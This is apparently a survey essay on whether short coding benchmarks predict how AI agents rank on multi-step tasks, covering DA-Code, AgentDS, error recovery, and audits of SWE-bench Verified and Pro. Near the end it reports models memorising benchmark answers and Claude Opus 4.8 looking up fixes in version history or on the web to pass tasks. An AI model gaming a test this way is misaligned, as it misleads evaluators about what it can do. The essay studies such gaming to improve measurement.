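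In the ReAct harness, GPT-5 scored 3.1 points higher than o3 on DS-1000, but the difference between the models varied widely on other measures. GPT-5 scored 24.8 points higher on SUPER-Expert and 8.1 higher on research, but 10.9 lower on CORE-Bench-Hard and 3.2 lower on DiscoveryBench. The two losses are within the margins of error, while the gain on SUPER-Expert is unlikely to be due to chance.

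DiscoveryBench is the closest of the four to ordinary data analysis, but it has the lowest correlation with DS-1000 among the ReAct agents. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came second of the nine ReAct agents on DS-1000 and sixth on DiscoveryBench. The low correlation could mean that choosing variables and forming a hypothesis require skills other than using the libraries. However, the DiscoveryBench scores are also close together, with seven of the 17 agents between 26.7% and 30.5% and margins of error of about five points. Random error that large lowers a correlation even if the two tests measure the same ability.

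The marking of the research tasks may reward a plausible report as well as completed research. On the easier half of these tasks, a baseline that Bragg and colleagues call Faker scored 39.2% at under three cents per task, while GPT-5 in ReAct scored 30.0% at 40 cents per task. The marking also gives credit for individual steps, and no agent completed every step on more than about 5% of the tasks.

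### DA-Code and the work around the calculation

AstaBench's tasks differ from those in DS-1000 in many ways at once. *DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to everyday data work. Of its 500 tasks, 100 involve cleaning and loading data, 100 involve machine learning and 300 involve exploring data. The average task comes with 5.7 files and has a reference solution of 85 lines, compared with 3.6 lines in DS-1000. The agent works on an isolated Linux computer with Python and database software. At each step it can run a system command, a Python program or a database query, or declare that it has finished. In the main experiments it had at most 20 steps.

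In one DA-Code task, the agent has to estimate the uncertainty in the variance of annual rainfall at the Sheffield weather station. It must resample the yearly totals 10,000 times, calculate the variance each time and save the distribution in 50 bins. The same calculation could be a DS-1000 problem, with the totals supplied in an array. In DA-Code, the agent gets a folder that also contains data about finch beaks, frog tongues and baseball. The Sheffield file has no column headings, separates its values with spaces and may begin with lines of text. The agent has to notice this, convert the text to numbers and add up the rainfall for each year before it can resample the totals. It must also convert the variance to square centimetres, which means dividing by 100 if the rainfall is in millimetres.

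Huang and colleagues made most tasks by taking a project with explicit instructions and replacing them with a short statement of the goal. The verifier scores a table as 1 if the required columns match the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. For a chart, it extracts the plotted numbers and the required settings, such as colours and labels, and both must match. Machine-learning tasks can earn partial credit:

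$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{base}}}\right)\right)$$

Here s is the agent's result, s_base is a simple method's result, and s_best is a top solution's result. If the simple method is right 60% of the time and the top solution 90%, an agent that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

In the first results, GPT-4 scored 30.5%, GPT-4o 29.1% and Claude 3 Opus 27.6%. The best open model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 22.6%. These figures are from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. GPT-4 produced a result for 99.4% of the tasks, and 76.8% of its code ran without an error, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than unfinished tasks. Across models, agents often guessed a file's name without looking in the folder, misread the task or kept failing to fix the same error. Their success rates rose steeply over the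 first five to ten steps and then levelled off.

One experiment separated planning from the rest of the work by giving GPT-4 step-by-step plans that human annotators had written for 100 of the tasks. GPT-4 scored 31.5% without the plans and 39.7% with them. The plans also helped with more than planning. The one for the Sheffield task, for instance, says that the file uses spaces and has no headings, so the agent has much less to inspect itself. The improvement shows that deciding what to do was an obstacle. But GPT-4 still lost about 60% of the marks with the plans, so a better test of planning alone wouldn't have predicted its score well either.

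Huang and colleagues compared the designs of DA-Code and DS-1000 but did not compare the same models' scores on both. Their results show why the agentic tasks are harder, but not whether the extra difficulty changes how the models rank.

### Asking once and letting the model revise

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the model from the effect of how it works. Luo and colleagues gave the same 17 challenges to models that had to answer in one go and to agents that could run code and revise it. The challenges come from six industries and include predicting how long food will keep and detecting insurance fraud. The data are artificial, and they put part of the information needed for a good prediction into extra material such as photographs, documents and customer reviews, so a standard method applied to the main table does poorly.

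A model that was prompted only once received the challenge description and a preview of the data, with the first four rows of each table and the names of some image files. It wrote a complete program, which the researchers ran. The agents had ten minutes per challenge to explore the files, test their code and submit predictions. All three agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, one in Claude Code and the others in the data-analysis tools MorphMind and Julius AI.

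The scores compare each system with the 29 teams in a competition that Luo and colleagues held in October 2025. Those teams could use any AI tools. A system in place r among n entrants gets (n + 1 − r)/n, so fifth place among 20 gives 0.8. The final score averages the challenge scores within each industry, then averages the six industry scores.

| System | Way of working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MorphMind with Opus 4.7 | Agent | 0.510 |
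| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Agent | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.5 | Asked once | 0.415 |
| Opus 4.7 | Asked once | 0.391 |
| Julius AI with Opus 4.7 | Agent | 0.382 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Asked once | 0.325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asked once | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o | Asked once | 0.183 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that working as an agent substantially improves performance, partly because Claude Code scored 0.275 higher than GPT-4o. But that comparison also changes the model. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 4.7, still asked once, accounts for 0.208 of the difference, and letting Opus 4.7 work in Claude Code adds the other 0.067. With the model fixed, the effect of working as an agent ranged from a loss of 0.009 in Julius AI to a gain of 0.119 in MorphMind.

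Even these differences reflect more than iteration. Luo and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning in the one-shot runs where they could, which may have lowered Opus 4.7's results. They also counted each agent's best submission, while each one-shot run produced a single program, with small repairs if it crashed. Both choices favour the agents. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind, the tool with the largest gain.

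The gain also varied by industry. Opus 4.7 did better in Claude Code overall, but in food production it scored 0.603 when asked once and 0.532 in Claude Code. In retail banking it scored 0.605 and 0.553. According to Luo and colleagues, the models asked once largely ignored the photographs and documents, and the agents, though able to inspect the data, also fell back on standard methods and missed much of the information in those files. The best human team, working with AI, scored 0.860. Several teams started with fully autonomous agents but switched to tools they could direct themselves.

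AgentDS can't show whether models rank differently when they work as agents, because only Opus 4.7 was tested both as an agent and with a single answer. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.7 when each gave a single answer. Finding out whether that lead lasts would require running GPT-5.5 and the other three models with the same three tools as Opus 4.7.

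## The same problem posed in one step and over many steps

A single-step benchmark and a multi-step one usually also differ in subject and difficulty, so a weak correlation between them doesn't show that working over many steps changes how the models rank. A cleaner experiment poses the same problem both ways. AgentDS did this in data science, but with only one model. Other researchers have done it with up to fifteen models, mostly on programming problems.

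### Mistakes that add up and mistakes that agents repair

If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 99% of its steps right will finish 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that gets 98% right will finish 13%. The extra steps widen the gap between the models but can't change which one does better, as in the earlier fifty-step example.

Repairs can. If a model makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps is

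$$P = \left(1 - e(1-r)\right)^n$$

| Model | Mistakes per step | Share repaired | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 37% |
| B | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| C | 2% | 80% | 67% |

C makes twice as many mistakes as A but finishes almost twice as often, because it repairs four-fifths of them. A single-step test would rank A higher because it measures only the mistakes. C would finish more often than A as long as it repaired more than half of its mistakes.

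In the made-up example of repairing the table export, the agent solved the task only because it noticed that its first edit had broken two tests. A single-step benchmark would have marked that edit wrong and given the agent no chance to correct it.

The formula is a simplification, since repairs take time and some mistakes are much harder to notice than others. It also assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it comes in a task. Short tests will rank real agents in the wrong order if repair rates vary widely and don't rise with accuracy, or if some models lose more accuracy than others as a task gets longer.

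### Failure rates on longer tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar arithmetic to data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR ran agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and recorded how long each task takes a human. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of t minutes is

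$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The formula also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

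Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because model C above repairs some of its mistakes and still fails at a constant rate. Its chance of an unrepaired mistake is 0.4% at every step, the same as for a model that makes a mistake at 0.4% of steps and repairs none.

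Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change, and for every model it appeared to fall as a task went on. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than expected from their half-life, and worse on short ones.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from curves like these whether the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing per minute on half of the tasks and a constant 10% chance on the other half. It will finish 63% of ten-minute tasks and 34% of forty-minute tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for every task, an agent that finished 63% of ten-minute tasks would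 finish only 15% of forty-minute tasks. The rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

Running an agent several times on each task helps separate the two explanations because it shows how much the tasks differ. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way, no model's failure rate clearly fell during a task. That analysis also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short one.

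### Steps that get harder inside a longer task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task with easy steps, where the difficulty depends only on how many steps there are. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan, and the prompt contains all the knowledge it needs.

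All but the smallest of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct through 15 turns in less than half of its attempts. Larger models kept it correct for more turns than smaller ones, although a one-step test would have given most of them about the same score.

Differences among the leading models of 2025, which could reason before answering, were just as hard to see from single steps. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If each step had the same chance of going wrong, these results would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. On a test of a thousand single steps, the three models would make about 0.1,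 0.5 and 1.9 mistakes on average, too few to rank them reliably.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with sets in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. They made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, so one mistake made the next more likely. But for the Qwen3 models that reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

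Two models with the same accuracy on a fresh prompt can therefore differ in how well they work after a mistake. A single-step test can't show this difference unless its prompt contains earlier mistakes, as some prompts taken from agent runs do.

Zhao found that a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task, even before it has made a mistake. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got a starting number and a list of multiplications and additions to apply in order, and had to report every intermediate result. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, with the same first 24 steps. Over 800 runs of each version, the model got those 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when they were part of a 96-step task.

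Most of the loss for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens. This contradicts the assumption behind Zhao's own analysis of METR's data, at least for sums of this kind. A model's accuracy on an isolated step may therefore overstate its accuracy on the same step in a longer job. But neither Zhao's task nor the running total involves an agent exploring, and in the running total the count ends at the first wrong answer, even if the model later corrects it.

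### How often agents recover

Few studies have measured recovery directly. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model to find mistakes in Qwen3-8B's runs on τ²-bench, which has customer-service tasks, and on a test of multi-turn tool calling. On τ²-bench, 96% of the runs contained a mistake. The agent recovered from 18.7% of its faulty steps, far below the 80% in the example. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may do much better.

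Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on whether it learns that something has gone wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for AI agents, every agent that tried to build on a forbidden site eventually found a permitted one, since the game reported the error. When no error message prompted them, the same agents left out later steps of a plan or details from instructions they had read much earlier. An agent working on the March sales report would get an error message if it misspelt a file name, but not if its total wrongly included returned goods.

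There is some evidence that more accurate models are not necessarily better at recovering from errors. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found only a partial correlation between how long a chain of tasks a model could complete and how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well even though they completed only moderately long chains. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), describes a 2025 comparison in which GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model was 94% accurate and corrected 16.7%.

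Even that difference would not have changed the ranking. Correcting 26.8% of its errors would bring GPT-3.5 to about 75%, and the stronger model would reach 95%. GPT-3.5 makes almost six times as many mistakes, so to catch up, it would have to leave uncorrected a share of them less than a sixth as large as the stronger model's. The stronger model's few errors may also have been on the hardest questions, which would make its correction rate look worse than it is.

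In *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) measured how well models repair the same programs in a single attempt and over several attempts. They collected 440 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems and gave each model one try at repairing them. If a program still failed, the model could revise it up to ten times, with a hint before each revision. The first hint described the symptom of the fault, and later hints became more specific if the model made no progress.

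| Model | Repaired at the first try | Repaired after hints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.7% | 85.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 23.0% | 85.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.4% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2% | 72.0% |

The hints helped the weaker models most, which narrowed the gaps between scores but hardly changed the order. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.92. GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth place to sixth, but the three models in the middle finished within two programs of each other. Part of the improvement came from having more tries. When the models could revise their programs without any hints, Gemini reached 78.6% and Qwen3 Coder reached 57.7%.

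These eight models cover a wide range of ability, which makes a high correlation likely. Also, the hints came from a system that knew the correct solution and the hidden tests, so the models never had to find out on their own that a program was wrong.

### Short coding problems behind a simulated user

Interactive versions of short tests go back at least to MINT (2023), which evaluates models that can use tools and receive feedback in words. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, point out that such benchmarks assume a single form of written feedback, whereas programmers respond to code in many ways. They took problems from LiveCodeBench, from APPS (a collection of programming puzzles) and from ClassEval, in which a model fills in the functions of a larger unit of code called a class. They then hid the details of each problem:

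1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cuts the description down to a one-sentence summary. For a puzzle about when an airline passenger will get lunch, the summary might leave out the order in which the attendants serve the seats.
2. The tested model writes a program from the summary.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now playing the user, compares the program with the full problem and a correct solution, and gives feedback without revealing the solution.
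4. The tested model revises its program. It sees its last attempt and the latest feedback but not the rest of the conversation.
5. This continues for up to five rounds, or until the program is correct.

The feedback took one of four forms: a sentence, a paragraph, suggested changes to particular lines of code, or a rewritten question. In another condition, the model criticised its own work without outside help. The table shows the share of tests passed, averaged over the models.

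| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one answer | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Summary, self-criticism only | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Summary, sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Summary, paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Summary, changes to the code | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Summary, rewritten question | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

Revising a program repeatedly helped little when the model didn't know what the user wanted. With good feedback from the user, models did about as well as they had when given the full problem. On APPS they did better, probably because the feedback also helped them solve the problems.

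The overall order of the ten models held up quite well between the two formats, although Pan and colleagues conclude that relative performance changes "radically". For the interview-level APPS problems, LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, the published scores give rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.96 between the full problem and each kind of feedback. Pan and colleagues use a different measure, on which identical rankings score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.73, and their results range from 0.04 to 0.36. Some of the changes were still large. On the APPS problems, DeepSeek-V3 came first with the full description and fifth with paragraph feedback.

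The set-up may explain some of the changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both one of the ten models tested and the simulated user, and the LiveCodeBench problems were all ones it had solved within two attempts. Another model, Reka, passed 67% of the ClassEval tests with the full problem and 60% with rewritten questions, but only about 10% with each of the other kinds of feedback. Such a large drop looks more like trouble with the format than a lack of programming skill.

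In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models all the information in a problem but spread it over several messages. One mathematics problem first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. They split 600 instructions for six kinds of task in this way and ran 15 models ten times on each. Scores fell by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their single-message performance, so the rewording was not the main cause.

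Models often guessed at missing details and gave a full answer too early, then stuck to it when new information arrived. Results also became much less predictable. For the same split instruction, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by about 50 points.

Posing the problems over many steps changed the models' ranking much less for coding than for Actions, a task in which the model writes calls to software tools. On the coding problems, which came from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, the average score fell from 72% to 51%, but the rank correlation between the two formats was 0.95. On Actions, the average fell from 90% to 51%, the correlation was only 0.54, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from third place to twelfth. Fisher's formula gives 95% intervals of 0.85 to 0.98 for coding and 0.04 to 0.82 for Actions, so the difference between the correlations is probably real.

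This is partly because nine of the 15 models scored 94% or more on Actions with complete instructions, so tiny differences decided their order, much as they would on a single step of the running total. Scores on the coding problems ranged from 19% to 99%, so the order there depended less on such differences.

Training can remove much of the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models can learn to cope with gradually revealed instructions by imitating the answers they give when they see the whole prompt at once. Two models with equal scores on complete prompts may therefore perform differently when instructions are revealed gradually, because only one has had this training.

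### Finding the right file and repairing the fault

A conversation with a user tests only part of what an agent does. The simulated users above knew what the model was missing and told it, whether or not it asked a useful question. In a repository, the agent has to decide where to look for the missing information and recognise what matters, so a model that adapts well to a user's corrections may still search badly. However, an agent in a repository can run its code and see the result, which the models in these conversations could not do.

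To isolate the effect of search, researchers can give a model an agentic task and tell it where the fault is. When Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023, Claude 2 still failed at nearly every task. *Loc2Repair* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Providing the correct files raised success rates by 6.6 points for Gemma 4, 7.4 for Qwen3.5 and 9.2 for GLM-4.7. Across the three models, 230 failures became successes, but 114 successes became failures. Correct files should rarely make a repair harder, so many of these changes are probably chance differences between runs.

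In *Beyond Localization* (2026), repair systems that received the correct location still solved fewer than half of their tasks. Having the location mainly helped them submit a patch more often, and many of those extra patches were wrong.

Studies of failed runs mostly agree that editing causes more failures than searching, but their figures vary widely:

| Study | What it found in failed repairs |
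|---|---|
| *BLAgent* (2026) | The search had found the correct file in 158 of 177 cases |
| *SWE-Next* (2026) | 75.7% failed because of the patch's quality and 8.7% because of the search |
| *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) | For two agents on SWE-bench Verified, 59% and 63% of the failed patches changed the correct file |
| *AgentForge* (2026) | 12 of 30 changed the wrong file or the wrong lines |

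The studies differ in what they count as finding a fault. BLAgent counts a search as successful if the correct file is among its top three suggestions, which is easier than choosing one file to edit. AgentForge counts an edit to the wrong lines of the right file as a failure to find the fault, and its sample is small. Fixing a fault can also require changes in several files, and an agent that finds only one of them has partly succeeded in its search. In SWE-Next, most of the poor patches were in the right part of the code but missed a special case or another detail that the tests check.

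If most failures come from the edit, a single prompt that includes the right files can still test much of what separates one agent from another. That would help to explain why RepoBench and the tests at the decisive step predicted SWE-bench Verified well. But an average over failures doesn't show whether models keep their order once they no longer have to search. *SHERLOC* (2026) provides a small comparison, using one harness and the tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

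| Model | Working alone | With ideal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 76.0% |

The gains are much larger than in Loc2Repair, possibly because the guidance included a diagnosis of the fault as well as its location. The top two models kept their ranks. The bottom two were half a point apart when they worked alone, but with the guidance the smaller model led by more than eleven points. In a second harness, Qwen3-Coder-30B was ahead both with and without the guidance. At least in the first harness, two models that looked equally good as agents differed in how well they could finish a repair once they had help finding the fault.

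## Whether saturation, faulty tests and harnesses explain the weak correlation

The comparisons so far treat the models' scores as exact. But all scores contain errors, which make the correlation between two tests weaker than the correlation between the abilities they measure. Someone who trusts short tests could argue that HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified would rank models in much the same order if both were accurate.

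### How errors weaken a correlation

When models' scores on a benchmark differ, part of the difference is real and part comes from errors, such as a lucky choice of tasks or a fault in the marking. The real share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread) is the benchmark's reliability. If the errors on two tests have nothing to do with each other or with ability, then

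$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.57. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation. It might lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the tests measure quite different skills.

Reliability depends on the models as well as the benchmark. With HumanEval's 164 tasks, a model that could solve 80% of all such tasks will typically score about three points too high or too low by chance. If the scores in a group of models have a standard deviation of ten points, chance accounts for a tenth of the variance and the reliability is 0.9. If the standard deviation is four points, the reliability is only about 0.4. (The real figures are slightly better, because all the models face the same tasks,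 and an easy selection raises every score.)

Attenuation pulls correlations towards zero but can't change their sign, so it can't explain the negative correlation between HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified in the study by Yu and colleagues. That study included only ten models, so the negative correlation could be due to chance.

Because a true correlation can't exceed 1, the formula also implies that two tests with a high observed correlation must both be fairly reliable. The bits-per-byte test had a ρ of 0.964 with SWE-bench Verified, which implies a reliability of at least 0.93 for each. (The formula is for Pearson's r, so this is approximate for ranks.) Even at the bottom of that correlation's 95% interval, the minimum would be 0.72. SWE-bench Verified therefore ranked these ten models fairly consistently, and errors in its scores can't have made a strong correlation with MBPP look weak.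 MBPP's reliability would have to be about 0.01 for a true correlation of 0.9 to produce the observed 0.09.

Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives more evidence that the benchmark is consistent. It fits a formula to the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks, with one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty. When results left out of the fit were paired, one success with one failure, the formula gave the success a higher probability in 94% of pairs. Much of that accuracy may come from its estimates of task difficulty rather than system ability. A benchmark can also be consistent and still wrong, because a model that has memorised a solution will pass that task every time.

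### Saturation and narrow ranges

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so high that it no longer separates them. Yu and colleagues suggest that MBPP has a similar problem. Their ten base checkpoints scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on it, while the finished models ranged from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. They argue that the MBPP scores are too close together to rank models that differ this much.

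Their own results contradict this as a general explanation. On RepoBench the checkpoints scored between 73.2% and 82.8%, about half the range of MBPP, yet RepoBench had the highest rank correlation of the six short tests. A narrow range doesn't lower rank correlation by itself, since halving every model's score would halve the range but keep the order the same. It can lower the correlation when the errors in the scores are large compared with the gaps between models.

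The gaps between the checkpoints' MBPP scores look large enough for a strong correlation to show. Ten scores that cover 19 points will usually have a standard deviation of about six. Even if a tester used only half of MBPP's 974 problems, chance would move a score by about two points. That gives a reliability of roughly 0.9, high enough for a true correlation of 0.9 to show up as more than 0.8. MBPP's weak correlation on these checkpoints must therefore have another explanation. MBPP may test a different skill, some checkpoints may have trained on similar problems, or the ten checkpoints may happen to fall in an unusual order.

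Saturation explains more when the models are all strong. In the AstaBench results, the DS-1000 scores of the five best agents have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about what chance alone would produce on a test of 900 problems (1.4). These scores could hardly have predicted anything about the five agents, even if data-science agents needed exactly the skills DS-1000 tests. A harder single-step test might separate them, so their results are not evidence that only an agentic test could.

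Agentic benchmarks saturate too. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

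| Fault | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra functions that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the model must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue the model is given, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the developers' original change fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the model is given a description of only one.

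The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated. Faults are probably much rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 could solve those reliably.

A task that no model can pass lowers all scores equally, so it does not change the ranking. A nearly impossible task distorts the ranking only if some models pass it for reasons unrelated to skill, most obviously because the answer was in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in Django 4.1.

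To check whether models from different companies had the same problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the developers' fix or exact task details for some of the tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's identifier. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't correct the scores for memorization.

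Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. If one model had memorized them and an equally good one had not, the benchmark would show a clear but false difference. Among the ten models in Yu and colleagues' study, 6.2 points would be enough to reorder the top three, which are within 2.6 points of one another. Adding 6.2 points to Nemotron-Nano's score of 38.8% would not move it past any other model.

Short tests have the same weakness. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that split HumanEval and MBPP problems by how closely they resemble training data. Models did better on the most similar problems than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. But if some base checkpoints had seen far more of these problems than others, their HumanEval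 scores would partly reflect that exposure. Unlike random error, contamination could even produce a negative correlation, if the developers of weaker models trained them more heavily on short problems.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed these separately:

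- AI agents with access to each task's repository ran tests and studied why models had failed. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision, and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken.
- Five software engineers examined each task and first formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. No one reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the filter may have missed some faulty ones. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This estimate is lower, but it counts only tasks that are ambiguous or have tests that are too narrow, while OpenAI also counts tasks with tests that are too lenient.

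### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Models can pass many of the broken tasks, so these tasks, about 30% of the total, do not cap scores at 70%. The best score had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks passed. Only about 512 tasks are intact, so the model with that score must have passed at least 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones, even if it solved every intact task.

Lenient tests are one reason. The engineers judged that the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests let incomplete repairs pass. Such tests raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them. A model may also infer an unstated requirement from how the rest of the project is written, which is a real skill, or it may remember or look up the original repair.

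Looking up solutions is common. Hyrax (2026) reports a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of how Claude Opus 4.8 passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model found the fix in the project's version history or on the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Lenient tests alone could explain why the score was still above 70%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the version history.

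Cursor's own model lost a similar amount when it could no longer look up answers. If every model lost about that much, the cheating would inflate scores without changing the models' ranking much. But a model that never looked up answers would score up to 14 points lower than one that did, and no short coding test would have predicted that gap.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, tried to measure how often a passing solution is wrong. They took 4,487 runs that had passed on five agentic benchmarks and had an AI agent compare each solution with the task's instructions. Where the agent suspected a missing requirement, it wrote a new test, and kept the test only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent then checked that the instructions really did ask for the behaviour. By this standard 34.4% of the passing runs were wrong:

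| Benchmark | Passing runs judged wrong | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from past fixes, so writing tests carefully evidently doesn't solve the problem. However, the judges were language models, and a cheaper version of the method often disagreed with the full one about which runs to reject. Yao and colleagues ran only one model on SWE-bench Verified and Pro, so their results can't show whether stricter marking would change how models rank on those benchmarks. A patch can pass even a complete set of tests and still be unacceptable to a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about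 half of the patches that pass.

### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can matter more than any of these faults. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard that all use Claude Opus 4.6:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Capy | 75.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% |
| TongAgents | 71.9% |
| Droid | 69.9% |
| Crux | 66.9% |
| Mux | 66.5% |
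| Terminus 2 | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% |

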